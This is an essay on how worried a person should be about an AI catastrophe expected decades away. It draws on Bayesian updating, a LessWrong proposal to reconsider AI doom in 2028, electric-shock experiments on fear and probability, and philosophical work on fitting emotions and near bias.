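Suppose someone thinks two views about AI are equally likely, one putting the chance of catastrophe at 30% every year and the other at 3%. Their estimate of the risk for the coming year is the average, 16.5%.

Then three years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 0.7³, or 34%, on the first view and 0.97³, or 91%, on the second. Their confidence in the first view should fall to

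0.34 / (0.34 + 0.91) = 27%.

The risk for the coming year is now 27.3% × 30% + 72.7% × 3%, which is 10.4%.

| Quiet years so far | Confidence in the 30% view | Risk in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 42% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 27% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 16% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 4% | 4.0% |

This person is right to be calmer after three years, but 10.4% a year is still a terrible risk. Three quiet years don't refute the alarmists, because there was about a one-in-three chance of them even if the alarmists were right. It would also be wrong to worry exactly as much as before. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard someone worried about AI say they would accept evidence as a reason for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning arguments that don't rest on evidence. That can't be right, because if a disaster in a given year would have supported a view, a year without one has to count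 at least slightly against that view.

For someone who expects the danger in 2066, a quiet decade means much less. If they are sure that the 10% chance of catastrophe falls between years 36 and 45, it is still 10% after ten quiet years. If they are sure of a constant hazard rate of 0.26% a year, the chance of catastrophe drops to 7.6% because only thirty years remain, but the risk for the next year is unchanged.

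If 2027 ends without AGI, that will be strong evidence against the shortest timelines but little evidence about whether AGI is dangerous. Suppose someone then lowers their estimate of the chance that AGI arrives from 80% to 60%, but still puts the chance of disaster if it arrives at 12.5%. Their overall estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 7.5%. It might fall further if they think people will use the extra time to make AI safer.

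### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in June, Valentine (2025) proposed a test to fellow members of LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. If the situation in 2028 still felt "basically like it does today", they would stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if it falls to a certain price. People would agree to the test 31 months ahead, before they had a reason to explain the result away.

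Valentine thought that AI posed a real problem, but suspected that some people who talk about doom are expressing a much older distress, and that they make each other feel worse by agreeing how terrible everything is. His parents remembered warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century. A friend of his compared the way people talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever but actually repeats in a loop.

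He also thought fear was the wrong response to a slow problem. Alarming everybody helps when a house is on fire, but when it is sinking into quicksand over decades, alarm exhausts people long before they are safe. He wanted the community to work out what kind of future it hoped for, so that it had something to aim for.

The main objection to *Consider chilling out in 2028* was its date. One reply estimated that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they already expected an ordinary 2028. Another suggested 2032 or 2034 instead, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then. Valentine answered that he hadn't known this, and that almost everything he heard was about the next few years.

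Others disagreed about when to relax. One person thought working as hard as possible now and resting in 2028 was "exactly the wrong policy", since the effort would matter more nearer the end. Another wanted to spend the next year acting as if timelines were short, while governments and the public were still making up their minds. A third worked about equally hard whatever the date, and a fourth pointed out that people could calm down immediately without doing less.

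Some respondents did say what would change their minds. One wrote that if AI hadn't produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, their confidence that existing methods would lead to superintelligence would drop from about 80% to 70%. By the averaging rule, their confidence would also have to rise if such a paper did appear. If they thought the chance of that was even, for example, it should rise to 90%.

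Taken literally, Valentine's condition now looks very unlikely to be met, since METR's findings at Anthropic, and the forecasts that moved earlier because of them, make late 2026 feel quite different from June 2025. Valentine also suggested a slower test of his theory about distress. If distress was biasing the forecasts, AI should keep arriving later than the community expected. This roughly happened in 2025, but the evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite.

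Elsewhere in the post, though, he worded the condition differently, saying that people should reconsider if by 2028 they saw more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. That could easily come true, but it wouldn't do much to show which view was right, because things would also look increasingly dire in 2028 if a real catastrophe were coming in 2032.

Faster progress and shorter timelines also don't prove that the fear is well founded. One reply to Valentine argued that a date passing quietly is evidence about when superintelligence will come, but says little about how dangerous it will be. The obvious way to find out how dangerous it is would be to build it and see whether anything terrible happens, which the reply compared to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". The reply also named two signs that would be reassuring earlier. One is that the first superintelligent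 systems might need so much computing power that only a few could run at once, which would give people time to adapt. The other is that progress in algorithms might slow down even though AI was writing much of the code, which would suggest that AI can't improve itself very quickly. The second sign hasn't appeared so far, since METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

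## How people in fact feel about distant and unlikely harms

If worry were proportional to expected harm, a 20% risk of catastrophe would worry people twice as much as a 10% risk, and a catastrophe in 2066 would worry them as much as an equally deadly one in 2036. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how fear responds to probability and delay, mostly by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. Their results suggest that fear tracks expected harm poorly, although several famous findings shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

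### Judging a risk and feeling it

Most theories of decision assume that people judge how likely and how bad each outcome is and then combine the two. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that people also react to risks with immediate fear or dread, and that when the feeling and the judgement disagree, they often act on the feeling. The judgement depends mostly on probability and severity, while the feeling depends more on how vividly people can picture the outcome, whether they have experienced anything like it, and how soon it is due.

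The fear someone feels now also differs from the fear they expect to feel later. The 35-year-old may be sure they would be terrified in 2066 and still feel nothing today.

According to Loewenstein and colleagues, a 1993 study found that people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", which includes terrorism. Flood insurance is hard to sell even with heavy subsidies, but people who have been in a flood, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy it. The difference remains after researchers allow for how likely each person thinks a flood is, so experience seems to do more than supply information.

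In the review's own experiment, 115 students imagined discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, with no other transport and a five-mile walk to their destination. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the worry they would feel if they stayed in the taxi at 3.71 on average, and a typical fellow student's at 3.16. They also rated themselves more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Students who saw a bigger difference in worry between themselves and the typical student tended to see a bigger difference in behaviour too. This fits the idea that worry drives the decision but doesn't prove it, because the students might have decided to get out first and then reported a level of worry to match.

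### A 1% chance and a 99% chance

The best-known evidence on probability comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). In one experiment, people said they would pay at most $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and at most $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay up to $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a brief but painful electric shock, and up to $10 to avoid a 99% chance. They would therefore pay less than 50% more to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely. If they had paid in proportion to the risk, people who would pay $10 at 99% would have paid only about ten cents at 1%.

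Loewenstein and colleagues' explanation is that fear is largely a response to the mental image of an outcome, and people picture a shock the same way whether or not it is likely. They also cite older experiments in which volunteers waited through a countdown to a possible shock. The volunteers' heart rate and sweating depended on how strong the shock would be but not on how likely it was, unless the experimenters said the chance was zero.

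In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) named this pattern probability neglect. People tend to disregard how unlikely a harm is when the risk arouses strong emotion, as in the public response to anthrax. If fear of AI works this way, someone who can vividly picture a takeover will be about as frightened by a 1% chance as by a 50% chance, and learning that the risk is half what they thought will bring them little relief.

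People respond strongly when a risk is eliminated. In a 1987 study of insect spray, people were willing to pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second cut is twice as large. No AI policy can guarantee zero risk. If a catastrophe would kill five billion people, a policy that cut its probability from 10% to 9% would prevent 50 million expected deaths, but it might not make anyone feel much safer.

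Another experiment, reported in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), compared people's choices about unpleasant outcomes with their choices about money. Forty students in Basel said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a drug. They then made one set of choices between drugs with different chances of causing side effects, and another between lotteries with the same chances of losing the amounts they had named. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia would choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

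The students picked the option with the better expected value 61% of the time for money but only 49% for side effects. They reversed their choice in 46% of the matched pairs. Guessing would also produce about 50%, so they may have answered the drug questions more carelessly. But when Pachur and colleagues tested which rule best described each student, more of the drug choices fitted a rule of avoiding the worst side effect regardless of its probability. In a later study, the researchers found that people paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

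Emotion may not be the whole explanation. *Valuing Money and Things*, a 2010 paper by McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, points out that money is easy to multiply by a probability because both are numbers. A 10% chance of losing $20 is equivalent to losing about $2, but there is no obvious way to take 10% of a shock. The end of civilisation is even harder to multiply by 10%, so people might treat a 10% risk and a 1% risk alike even if they fear neither.

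The evidence has also become weaker since 2001. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Of those with only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% of those who were certain to get it. Each group had 20 people, so the difference was seven people. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 participants, of whom 47% chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction.

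A failed experiment about kisses doesn't refute one about shocks, but a study with real shocks also casts doubt on the idea that fear makes people ignore probability. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), Berns and colleagues gave 37 people 180 trials each in which they might receive a shock. They described the choices with a formula that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had devised for gambles with money:

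w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it carries in the decision, and γ measures how far the two differ. If γ is 1, they are equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses of money, which makes a 1% chance count as about 4%, a 10% chance as about 17%, and a 99% chance as about 94%. Berns and colleagues got similar figures for shocks. With γ at 0.69, a 99% chance carries about 24 times the weight of a 1% chance, but in the experiment with imagined shocks, people would pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

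People who face real shocks repeatedly therefore seem to take probability into account about as well as they do with money, while exaggerating small chances. The 35-year-old can't go through 180 trials of an AI catastrophe and has to imagine it, as the people who offered $7 and $10 had to imagine the shock. The 35-year-old's worry may well be less sensitive to probability than the 2007 results suggest.

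### Fear while waiting

Delay has been easier to study with real shocks, because an experimenter can make people wait. In 1971, Breznitz told volunteers that a strong shock would come in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. The 12-minute group had a lower average heart rate than the other two, which did not differ from each other. In 1976, Monat used waits of 1, 3 and 12 minutes and found that people with longer waits had lower heart rates, sweated less and reported less anxiety. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that fear tends to grow as a bad event approaches, even when people's view of its probability and severity stays the same.

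The growing fear can change what people do. Welch offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six later backed out. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. Welch repeated the study, showing about half the students two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before they decided. Of the 30 who didn't see the film, 10 agreed at first and 4 still agreed on the day. Of the 32 who saw it, 2 agreed and both backed out. The groups were small, and some students may have backed out because people also pay more attention to practical drawbacks as an event gets closer. Still, most of those who volunteered a week ahead did not foresee how they would feel on the day.

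If fear of AI follows the same pattern, the 35-year-old could become much more frightened in the 2060s without learning anything new. But the pattern may not extend from a 12-minute wait or a week's notice to forty years, and the volunteers knew when the bad event would come.

In 1972, Monat, Averill and Lazarus studied people waiting for an electric shock. When people knew when the shock would come, they became more aroused as it approached. When they knew only that it would come at some point, their arousal tended to fall during the wait, and they were more inclined to think about something else. People who expect an AI catastrophe are in a similar position, since nobody can tell them the date. The experiment gives some reason to expect that many of them will get used to the threat instead of becoming steadily more afraid. A forecast that names a year might prevent that, at least among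 people who believe it.

### Choosing more pain to have it sooner

Many people prefer to get pain over with, although ordinary discounting implies that they should put it off for as long as possible because later pain counts for less. In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread* (2006), Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 people as they waited up to about half a minute for a shock to the foot. When the volunteers could choose, roughly a quarter disliked waiting so much that they preferred a stronger shock soon to a weaker one later.

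Story and colleagues tested longer delays in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), using real shocks up to 15 minutes away and imaginary dental appointments up to about eight months away. People generally disliked pain more the longer they had to wait for it, but each extra stretch of waiting added less than the one before. A minority most disliked pain at an intermediate delay. In an earlier study by George Loewenstein, students said they would pay more to avoid a shock in ten years than an immediate one.

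This is consistent with the finding that people are calmer during longer waits, because a longer wait can be less frightening at each moment and still contain more fear in total. For example, suppose a pain counts as 100 if it comes now and as 100 / 1.03^t if it comes in t years, a discount rate of 3% a year. Suppose also that the person dreads the pain while they wait, and that the dread in the year that starts s years before the pain counts as 5 / 1.1^s. This is about 4.5 in the final year, but only 0.1 in the first year of a forty-year wait.

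| Years until the pain | Pain after discounting | Dread added up over the wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 86 | 19 | 105 |
| 10 | 74 | 31 | 105 |
| 40 | 31 | 49 | 80 |

With these invented numbers, a pain five or ten years away is worse than the same pain now. A pain forty years away is less bad overall, even though it causes the most dread. Simple discounting counts only the second column, so it leaves out the suffering a delayed harm can cause long before it arrives. Even ten minutes of worry a day for forty years adds up to about 100 days.

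The shocks in these experiments were certain, whereas the 35-year-old thinks there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe will never happen. It makes sense to get an unavoidable dental appointment over with, but bringing a catastrophe forward would remove any chance to prevent it.

### Whether distant things seem abstract

Psychologists have often used construal-level theory as another explanation for why far-off dangers leave people calm. The theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or are distant in time, space or social terms. Locking a door, for example, is putting a key in a lock when thought of concretely, and making the house secure when thought of abstractly. If the theory is right, a catastrophe in 2066 should bring to mind a phrase like "the end of civilisation", while one next year would bring to mind power cuts and empty shops. Since people fear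 what they can picture, the distant catastrophe would frighten them less.

The theory has done badly in recent tests. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) organised laboratories to test all four kinds of distance, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The original experiment on distance in time had found a difference in abstraction of 0.92 standard deviations between people thinking about the near and the distant future, but the new study found a difference of 0.08. With the old figure, a randomly chosen person from the distant-future group would have thought more abstractly than one from the near-future group about 74% of the time. With the new one, it is about 52%, close to the 50% expected if distance had no effect.

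Distance in space and low probability had even smaller effects, at 0.04 and 0.03. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared once the researchers allowed for a flaw in the questionnaire, which had mixed up how abstract the answers were with how pleasant they sounded.

A separate team repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of construal level theory with samples two and a half times as large. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 failed to replicate.

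These results undermine the common explanation that AI risk feels unreal because it lies far in the future. A person who has read a detailed account of a catastrophe in 2066 may picture it more clearly than one they have merely been told to expect next year. But the experiments measured how people think about things, not how frightened they are, so they don't show that people fear distant threats as much as near ones. They are also consistent with the finding that fear grows as a shock gets closer.

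### Why climate change does not frighten people much

Elke Weber, one of the psychologists behind the risk-as-feelings account, applied it to climate change in a 2006 paper subtitled "Why global warming does not scare us (yet)". She argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that global warming caused most people little worry because its harms were delayed and people learned about them from statistics. Few people in rich countries had suffered serious harm that they would blame on the climate.

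Loewenstein and colleagues had already suggested that evolution might be part of the reason. People, like other primates, learn very quickly to fear snakes and spiders, but they are slow to fear guns, cars or cigarettes, which kill far more people. Governments may be convinced that global warming calls for costly action but lack the public fear needed to support it. But public alarm over something experts consider trivial, such as traces of cyanide in Chilean grapes, can force officials to act.

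Weber's account combines several causes, so it is hard to tell how much delay matters on its own. AI is also easier to picture than climate change, because hundreds of millions of people talk to AI systems and films have shown hostile machines for decades, whereas nobody can see carbon dioxide. But as with climate change in 2006, hardly anyone has lived through the kind of disaster that the warnings describe.

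Weber also proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe often argue similarly that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing.

### What people feel about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as misinformation, or its benefits. People who read the catastrophic headlines remained just as concerned about present harms. In every group, people were more concerned about bias, misinformation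 and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against a finite pool of worry, at least over the few minutes an online experiment lasts. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that people should generally presume that claims that one worry displaces another are false. Months of front-page coverage could still crowd out other subjects, even if a handful of headlines does not. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate about present and future risks shouldn't be "either-or".

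Catastrophe is further away than present harms, but it is also less familiar, less certain and much worse, so we can't conclude that people care less about it because of the distance. A similar difficulty arises with *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than warnings about extinction. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and can't see where they fit into a story about the end of humanity, none of which is simply a matter of the date being distant.

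A 1966 study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe gives some support to the idea that people avoid thinking about death. Visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have a chest X-ray than those who saw milder ones, but they also cut down more on smoking. A very frightening account of AI might likewise move people to act while making them less willing to hear more about it.

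To isolate the effect of the date, an experimenter would have to describe the same catastrophe with the same probability to everyone, but tell some people it would come in 2036 and others in 2066. The second group might still be calmer because they thought somebody would prevent it in the extra thirty years, so the experimenter would need to ask about that too.

Many people evidently accept that AI might be a danger to everyone without feeling troubled by it from day to day. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities that spring, roughly seven in ten said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the harm AI might do. The two polls had different respondents and questions, and "could threaten" may mean a very small chance. Both polls are more than three years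 old, and news about AI since then may have made people more worried.

Even people who work on the problem can feel little fear. Stuart Russell, who had called the public reaction to superintelligent AI "underwhelming", said in a 2025 interview that he had once felt no "visceral fear" himself, but that the danger now felt closer. By then AI had improved a lot and many forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier, so it's unclear from his remark whether he was responding to the earlier dates, to the evidence or to seeing the machines work.

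Loewenstein and colleagues call it "highly adaptive" to fear near threats more than distant ones, because an animal equally afraid of both wouldn't survive long. That may explain why people have this tendency, but it doesn't show that the tendency is right for a danger that could take decades to prepare for. The experiments on probability have a similar limitation. When people offer $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, the two prices are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show whether people fear the unlikely shock too much or the likely one too little.

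## What fear is fitting for a harm forty years away

Experiments can show that people are calmer about a distant harm than a near one, but whether they are too calm depends on how much fear the harm merits. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, gives the example of someone who envies a rival for winning a promotion, then learns that the rival never got it. If the envy persists, it isn't fitting, even if it makes the person work harder.

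Fear is prudent when it is useful to feel. Someone crossing an icy footbridge above a long drop could fall, so their fear is fitting. But if the fear makes their legs shake, they are more likely to fall and would be better off without it.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, the philosophers who did most to establish this way of talking, warn against deciding whether an emotion fits by asking whether it is good to feel. A review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a racist joke that is funny, so amusement fits it even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude from those moral reasons that amusement doesn't fit. People can make a similar mistake about AI. Some argue that there can't be much to fear because panic never helped anybody, while others argue that everyone ought to be more frightened because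 frightened people would do more.

### The argument for equal fear

Fear of a harmless insect has what D'Arms and Jacobson call the wrong "shape", because the insect isn't dangerous. Fear can also have the wrong "size". Fritz imagines learning that there is a significant chance of a massive ecological disaster, and feeling only the twinge he gets when his niece is about to stub her toe. Fear is the right response to the disaster, but this fear is far too weak.

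The 35-year-old's calm about 2066 might be too small in the same way. The argument for that is short:

1. How much fear a harm merits depends only on how bad it is and how likely it is.
2. Moving a harm forty years into the future makes it neither less bad nor less likely.
3. So a harm forty years away merits as much fear as an equally bad and equally likely harm tomorrow.

If the 35-year-old heard tonight that there was a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe tomorrow, they would probably be terrified, and few people would call that an overreaction. The argument implies that the catastrophe they expect around 2066 merits the same terror today.

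Distant harms are often less likely, because people have more time to prevent them and forecasts have more time to go wrong. But the 35-year-old already took account of both when they settled on 10%, so they can't lower the estimate again for the same reasons.

Whether the later harm is equally bad depends on whether we consider one person or humanity as a whole. A catastrophe tomorrow would be much worse for the 35-year-old than one at 75, since they would lose the forty years in between. For humanity, the difference is much smaller, because many of the people who will be alive in 2066 haven't been born yet, and a 20-year-old then will have as much to lose as a 20-year-old does now. The argument is therefore more plausible as a claim about fear for everybody than about fear for oneself.

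### Aristotle on nearness

Aristotle would say that how close a harm is matters, as well as how bad and how likely it is. The *Rhetoric* defines fear as pain at the mental picture of a destructive or painful evil to come, and the evil has to seem close. "We do not fear things that are a very long way off," he writes. His example is death, which everyone expects but which doesn't trouble people while it is far away.

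Aristotle's Rhetoric says that people do not fear harms that are far off. He was teaching public speakers how to frighten an audience, so he was describing when people feel fear, and his description fits experiments in which volunteers grew more afraid as a shock approached. But this doesn't show that distant harms merit no fear, since many people also don't fear cigarettes, which do merit it.

Bordini and Torrengo (2020), in *Frightening Times*, give a stronger reason to think that nearness is part of fear itself. They describe a schoolboy who sees a bully in the corridor and is afraid, finding him dangerous because of a beating that might come later. They think that in every real episode of fear, something seems dangerous because of a harm still to come. They add that in simple cases, such as meeting a growling dog, fear includes a feeling of imminence, as if the harm were moving towards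 us and would arrive unless we acted in time. If all fear includes this feeling, then fear of a catastrophe in 2066 is unfitting, because it presents the harm as imminent when it isn't.

At most, this would entitle the 35-year-old to do without the pounding heart. It wouldn't justify feeling nothing. Bordini and Torrengo say that the feeling of imminence carries no precise information about how much time is left, and they limit their claim to simple cases. Fears that start from thinking, rather than from seeing a dog, probably lead to action through slower and more abstract reasoning. If "fear" is the wrong word for an emotion about 2066, we can use "anxiety" instead. On the account Fritz starts from, anxiety fits whenever an outcome would be bad and a person's evidence leaves open whether it will happen. The outcome doesn't have to be near, so someone could restate the whole argument in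 terms of anxiety.

Fritz himself gives an example that is harder to reconcile with equal fear. Someone you love has dangerous surgery, and you learn at 8 a.m. that you won't hear the result until a minute after midnight. The possible outcomes are no worse and no more likely at midnight than at noon, yet Fritz thinks it is entirely fitting to be more anxious at midnight, just before the news. If he is right, how much fear is fitting depends on more than how bad and how likely the outcomes are.

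In this example, the moment of finding out gets closer but the harm does not, because the surgery has already succeeded or failed. If the approach of that moment is what makes more anxiety fitting, the 35-year-old has some reason to be less anxious today than they would be the day before a decisive test of a superintelligent machine. But no such test is scheduled for 2066 or any other year, so they can't use the example to work out when their anxiety should grow.

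### Does fear have to be useful?

Another objection to equal fear appeals to the function of fear. Bordini and Torrengo suggest that animals do better if they react quickly to imminent harm, and that the feeling of imminence may be part of the mechanism that makes them react. Someone could conclude that fear is fitting only when there is something to do soon, and that a harm forty years away therefore merits little fear today.

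That conclusion wouldn't always follow, because the last chance to start on a remedy can come decades before the harm, as with a treaty that takes 25 years. On this view, how much fear is fitting depends on how much harm delay would do, rather than on the date of the catastrophe.

Oddly, though, if fear is fitting only when a person can act, a nurse who can do little about AI should be calmer than a civil servant who drafts rules for AI companies, even though their children face the same danger.

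Fritz rejects the view for a similar reason. In his original version of the surgery case, the operation is already over, success and serious harm are equally likely, and the result will be known in five minutes. Nothing anyone does in those five minutes can change the result, yet anxiety is plainly fitting. He compares the usefulness of anxiety to a bribe. If someone offers you a thousand dollars not to be amused by a joke, you have a reason not to laugh, but the joke is still just as funny.

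Aristotle says that fear "sets us thinking what can be done", and that people stop being afraid when they have no hope left, like men flogged almost to death. He also says that dangers are more terrible when we can't do anything about them. Both can be true, as in the surgery case, where the family in the waiting room can still hope although they can't help. Fear seems to require some hope of escape but not control over the outcome, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has plenty of hope.

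People can also act against a danger without fearing it. Paytas (2021), in *Be not afraid*, points out that wanting to avoid a threat isn't always a sign of fear. He argues that a fearless person acts on their values more reliably than a brave person who has to overcome fear, and he defends this ideal even when fear would be fitting. If he is right, the civil servant may do the job better without fear, but that is a point about prudence and doesn't make the danger any smaller.

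### Near bias

The claim that delay doesn't make a harm less bad has a long history. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares choosing a smaller pleasure soon over a larger one later to thinking an object is small because it is far away. Near bias means caring less about a good or bad event merely because it is further in the future.

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, invents a man called Proximus who knows all the facts, has this bias and doesn't regret it. Proximus often puts off a pain even though he knows the delay will make it much worse. Parfit thinks the best objection to the bias is that a later pain will be no less painful when it comes.

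He then shows that someone who cares only about their own interests can't use this objection. Pain is no less painful when a stranger feels it, yet such a person ignores it. Proximus can ask why it is reasonable to care who feels a pain but unreasonable to care when they feel it.

This reply works only against people who favour themselves. Someone who cares equally about everyone alive in 2066 can tell Proximus that neither the date nor the identity of the victims makes their deaths less bad. Parfit's objection is therefore more secure for a catastrophe that kills billions than for the 35-year-old's own death.

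The philosopher Meghan Sullivan also attacks near bias as arbitrary in her book *Time Biases* (2018). Podgorski (2025) sets out the argument in *Rationality and Time Bias*. It holds that a rational person's preferences don't depend on differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. He illustrates this with Garfield, who would rather have a painful operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, just because he hates pain on Mondays. Most people find this irrational, since the day of the week gives no reason to accept more pain. Opponents of near bias say that putting pain off until later gives no reason to accept more of it either.

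Podgorski finds the argument less conclusive than it looks. Followers of David Hume deny that our basic preferences need reasons. Others hold that a preference is acceptable unless there is a reason against it. People who want to condemn even Garfield have to reject both positions.

Podgorski is also unconvinced by the usual defence of near bias. Parfit and others have argued that a person has reason to care less about their distant self because they will share fewer memories, beliefs and values with that self. Podgorski answers with a version of Jekyll and Hyde. Jekyll needs a painful operation. It will last one hour if he has it as himself, or two hours if he has it during a day when a pill has wiped his memories and changed his personality. It seems obvious that he should choose the single hour, even though he has so little in common with the man who would suffer for two. Even if this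 defence worked, it would only excuse the 35-year-old for caring less about their own fate at 75, not about anyone else's.

Another argument is that near bias can make people work against themselves. In Podgorski's example, Subira prefers ten units of pleasure in two months to five in one month, but just before the first month ends, the five seem so close that she prefers them. She would pay a small fee now to swap the five for the ten and another fee later to swap back, and end up where she started, minus two fees. Only certain patterns of near bias cause this, but human near bias seems to follow one of them. Someone at 35 may sincerely intend to start work on a distant danger next year and then, when next year arrives, prefer an easier life again.

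People are much more comfortable with another preference about time, which is for pain to be in the past rather than the future. In one of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either they had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or they will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, because that pain would be over. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, takes the popularity of such preferences as evidence that equal concern for every part of one's life is less natural than it sounds. *Against Time Bias* (2015), by Preston Greene and Sullivan, argues that anyone who rejects near bias must, to be consistent, also reject this bias towards the future and be neutral about time altogether.

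Anxiety seems to depend on whether an outcome is still unknown, not on whether it lies in the past. A family in a waiting room can be anxious about an operation that has already finished, and their anxiety ends when they hear the result. Timing appears to matter because nobody is afraid of a catastrophe they know to be over, but in that case they also know the outcome.

All these arguments are about what people should prefer. They give good reason to think that deaths in 2066 are no less bad than deaths tomorrow, but they don't settle whether fear should depend only on how bad and how likely a harm is. Someone could, without contradiction, spend as much to prevent a death in 2066 as one tomorrow and still be more frightened of the one tomorrow.

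### Forty years of fear

Nobody could stay terrified for forty years. If fearing a distant harm as much as an imminent one required that, it would be tempting to dismiss the idea as absurd.

Fritz defends a nearly as demanding view, that we fall short if we don't feel an emotion that is fitting. He argues that a mere twinge is too little anxiety about an ecological disaster, and that it would be strange if feeling nothing were any better. Even very small risks can merit anxiety. He imagines a lottery in which you have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing your most prized possessions and spending three months in solitary confinement, and he thinks some anxiety would still be fitting at one in 100,000. Everyone is aware of many worse risks, including cancer, war and the loss of a job. Feeling all the anxiety that is fitting would make us miserable, so he thinks almost anyone who manages their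 emotions sensibly will feel less.

One way to reduce the demand is to say that anxiety is called for only while we are thinking about the danger. Fritz objects that people could then escape it by refusing to think about anything unpleasant. Another way is to say that anxiety is called for only when the risk is serious enough. Fritz replies with an example in which we watch through a transparent barrier as a child plays with a toy that has a 5% chance of blinding the child in one eye. Watching closely and feeling nothing would seem wrong, so the threshold must be low, and a 10% chance of billions of deaths would be far above it.

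In a later paper, *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like*, Fritz takes a milder position. He argues that a fitting emotion is sometimes required and sometimes only permitted, and that a kind of emotionlessness he calls apathy can itself be fitting or unfitting.

The appeal to attention seems close to right for the forty-year case if we add that a person has to give the danger some attention. Bordini and Torrengo note that someone can be afraid of snakes while asleep, because being afraid of snakes is a standing tendency to feel fear when one appears. In this sense, the 35-year-old can be afraid of an AI catastrophe for forty years and feel the fear on only a few evenings a year. Someone who is never troubled, even when they deliberately think the danger through, lacks that tendency.

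The phrase "as much fear" is also ambiguous. It could mean fear that is equally strong at any moment or the same amount of fear in total. A harm expected tomorrow leaves one day to fear it, while a harm forty years away leaves about 14,600. If the totals should match, one day's terror spread over forty years is almost nothing on any particular day. Fritz means strength when he says that an emotion has the wrong size, but the argument for equal fear gives no reason to prefer that reading.

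It might also be fitting for fear to fade. The philosopher Oded Na'aman argues that it is fitting for grief to diminish over the years, even though the loss stays as great as it was. If anxiety works like this, the 35-year-old could have a bad month when they first take the risk seriously and then calm down without making any mistake. Fritz points out that anxiety doesn't always work this way, as the wait until midnight shows. But that wait ends with news, and anxiety during a wait that may never end with news could be more like grief.

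### The comparison with one's own death

A 40-year-old already expects to die in about forty years. The probability is far higher than 10%, and for them the loss is total. Yet most 40-year-olds are calm about it most of the time. If their calm is fitting, it is hard to see why a less likely death equally far off should frighten them more.

Carlsmith uses the example of death to question people's calm about a distant harm. People know that they will die, but when a doctor shows them the scans and says they have months to live, they feel as if they are learning it for the first time. He thinks they could have taken in most of this earlier. He adds that a person's gut feeling that they won't die is hardly evidence that they won't.

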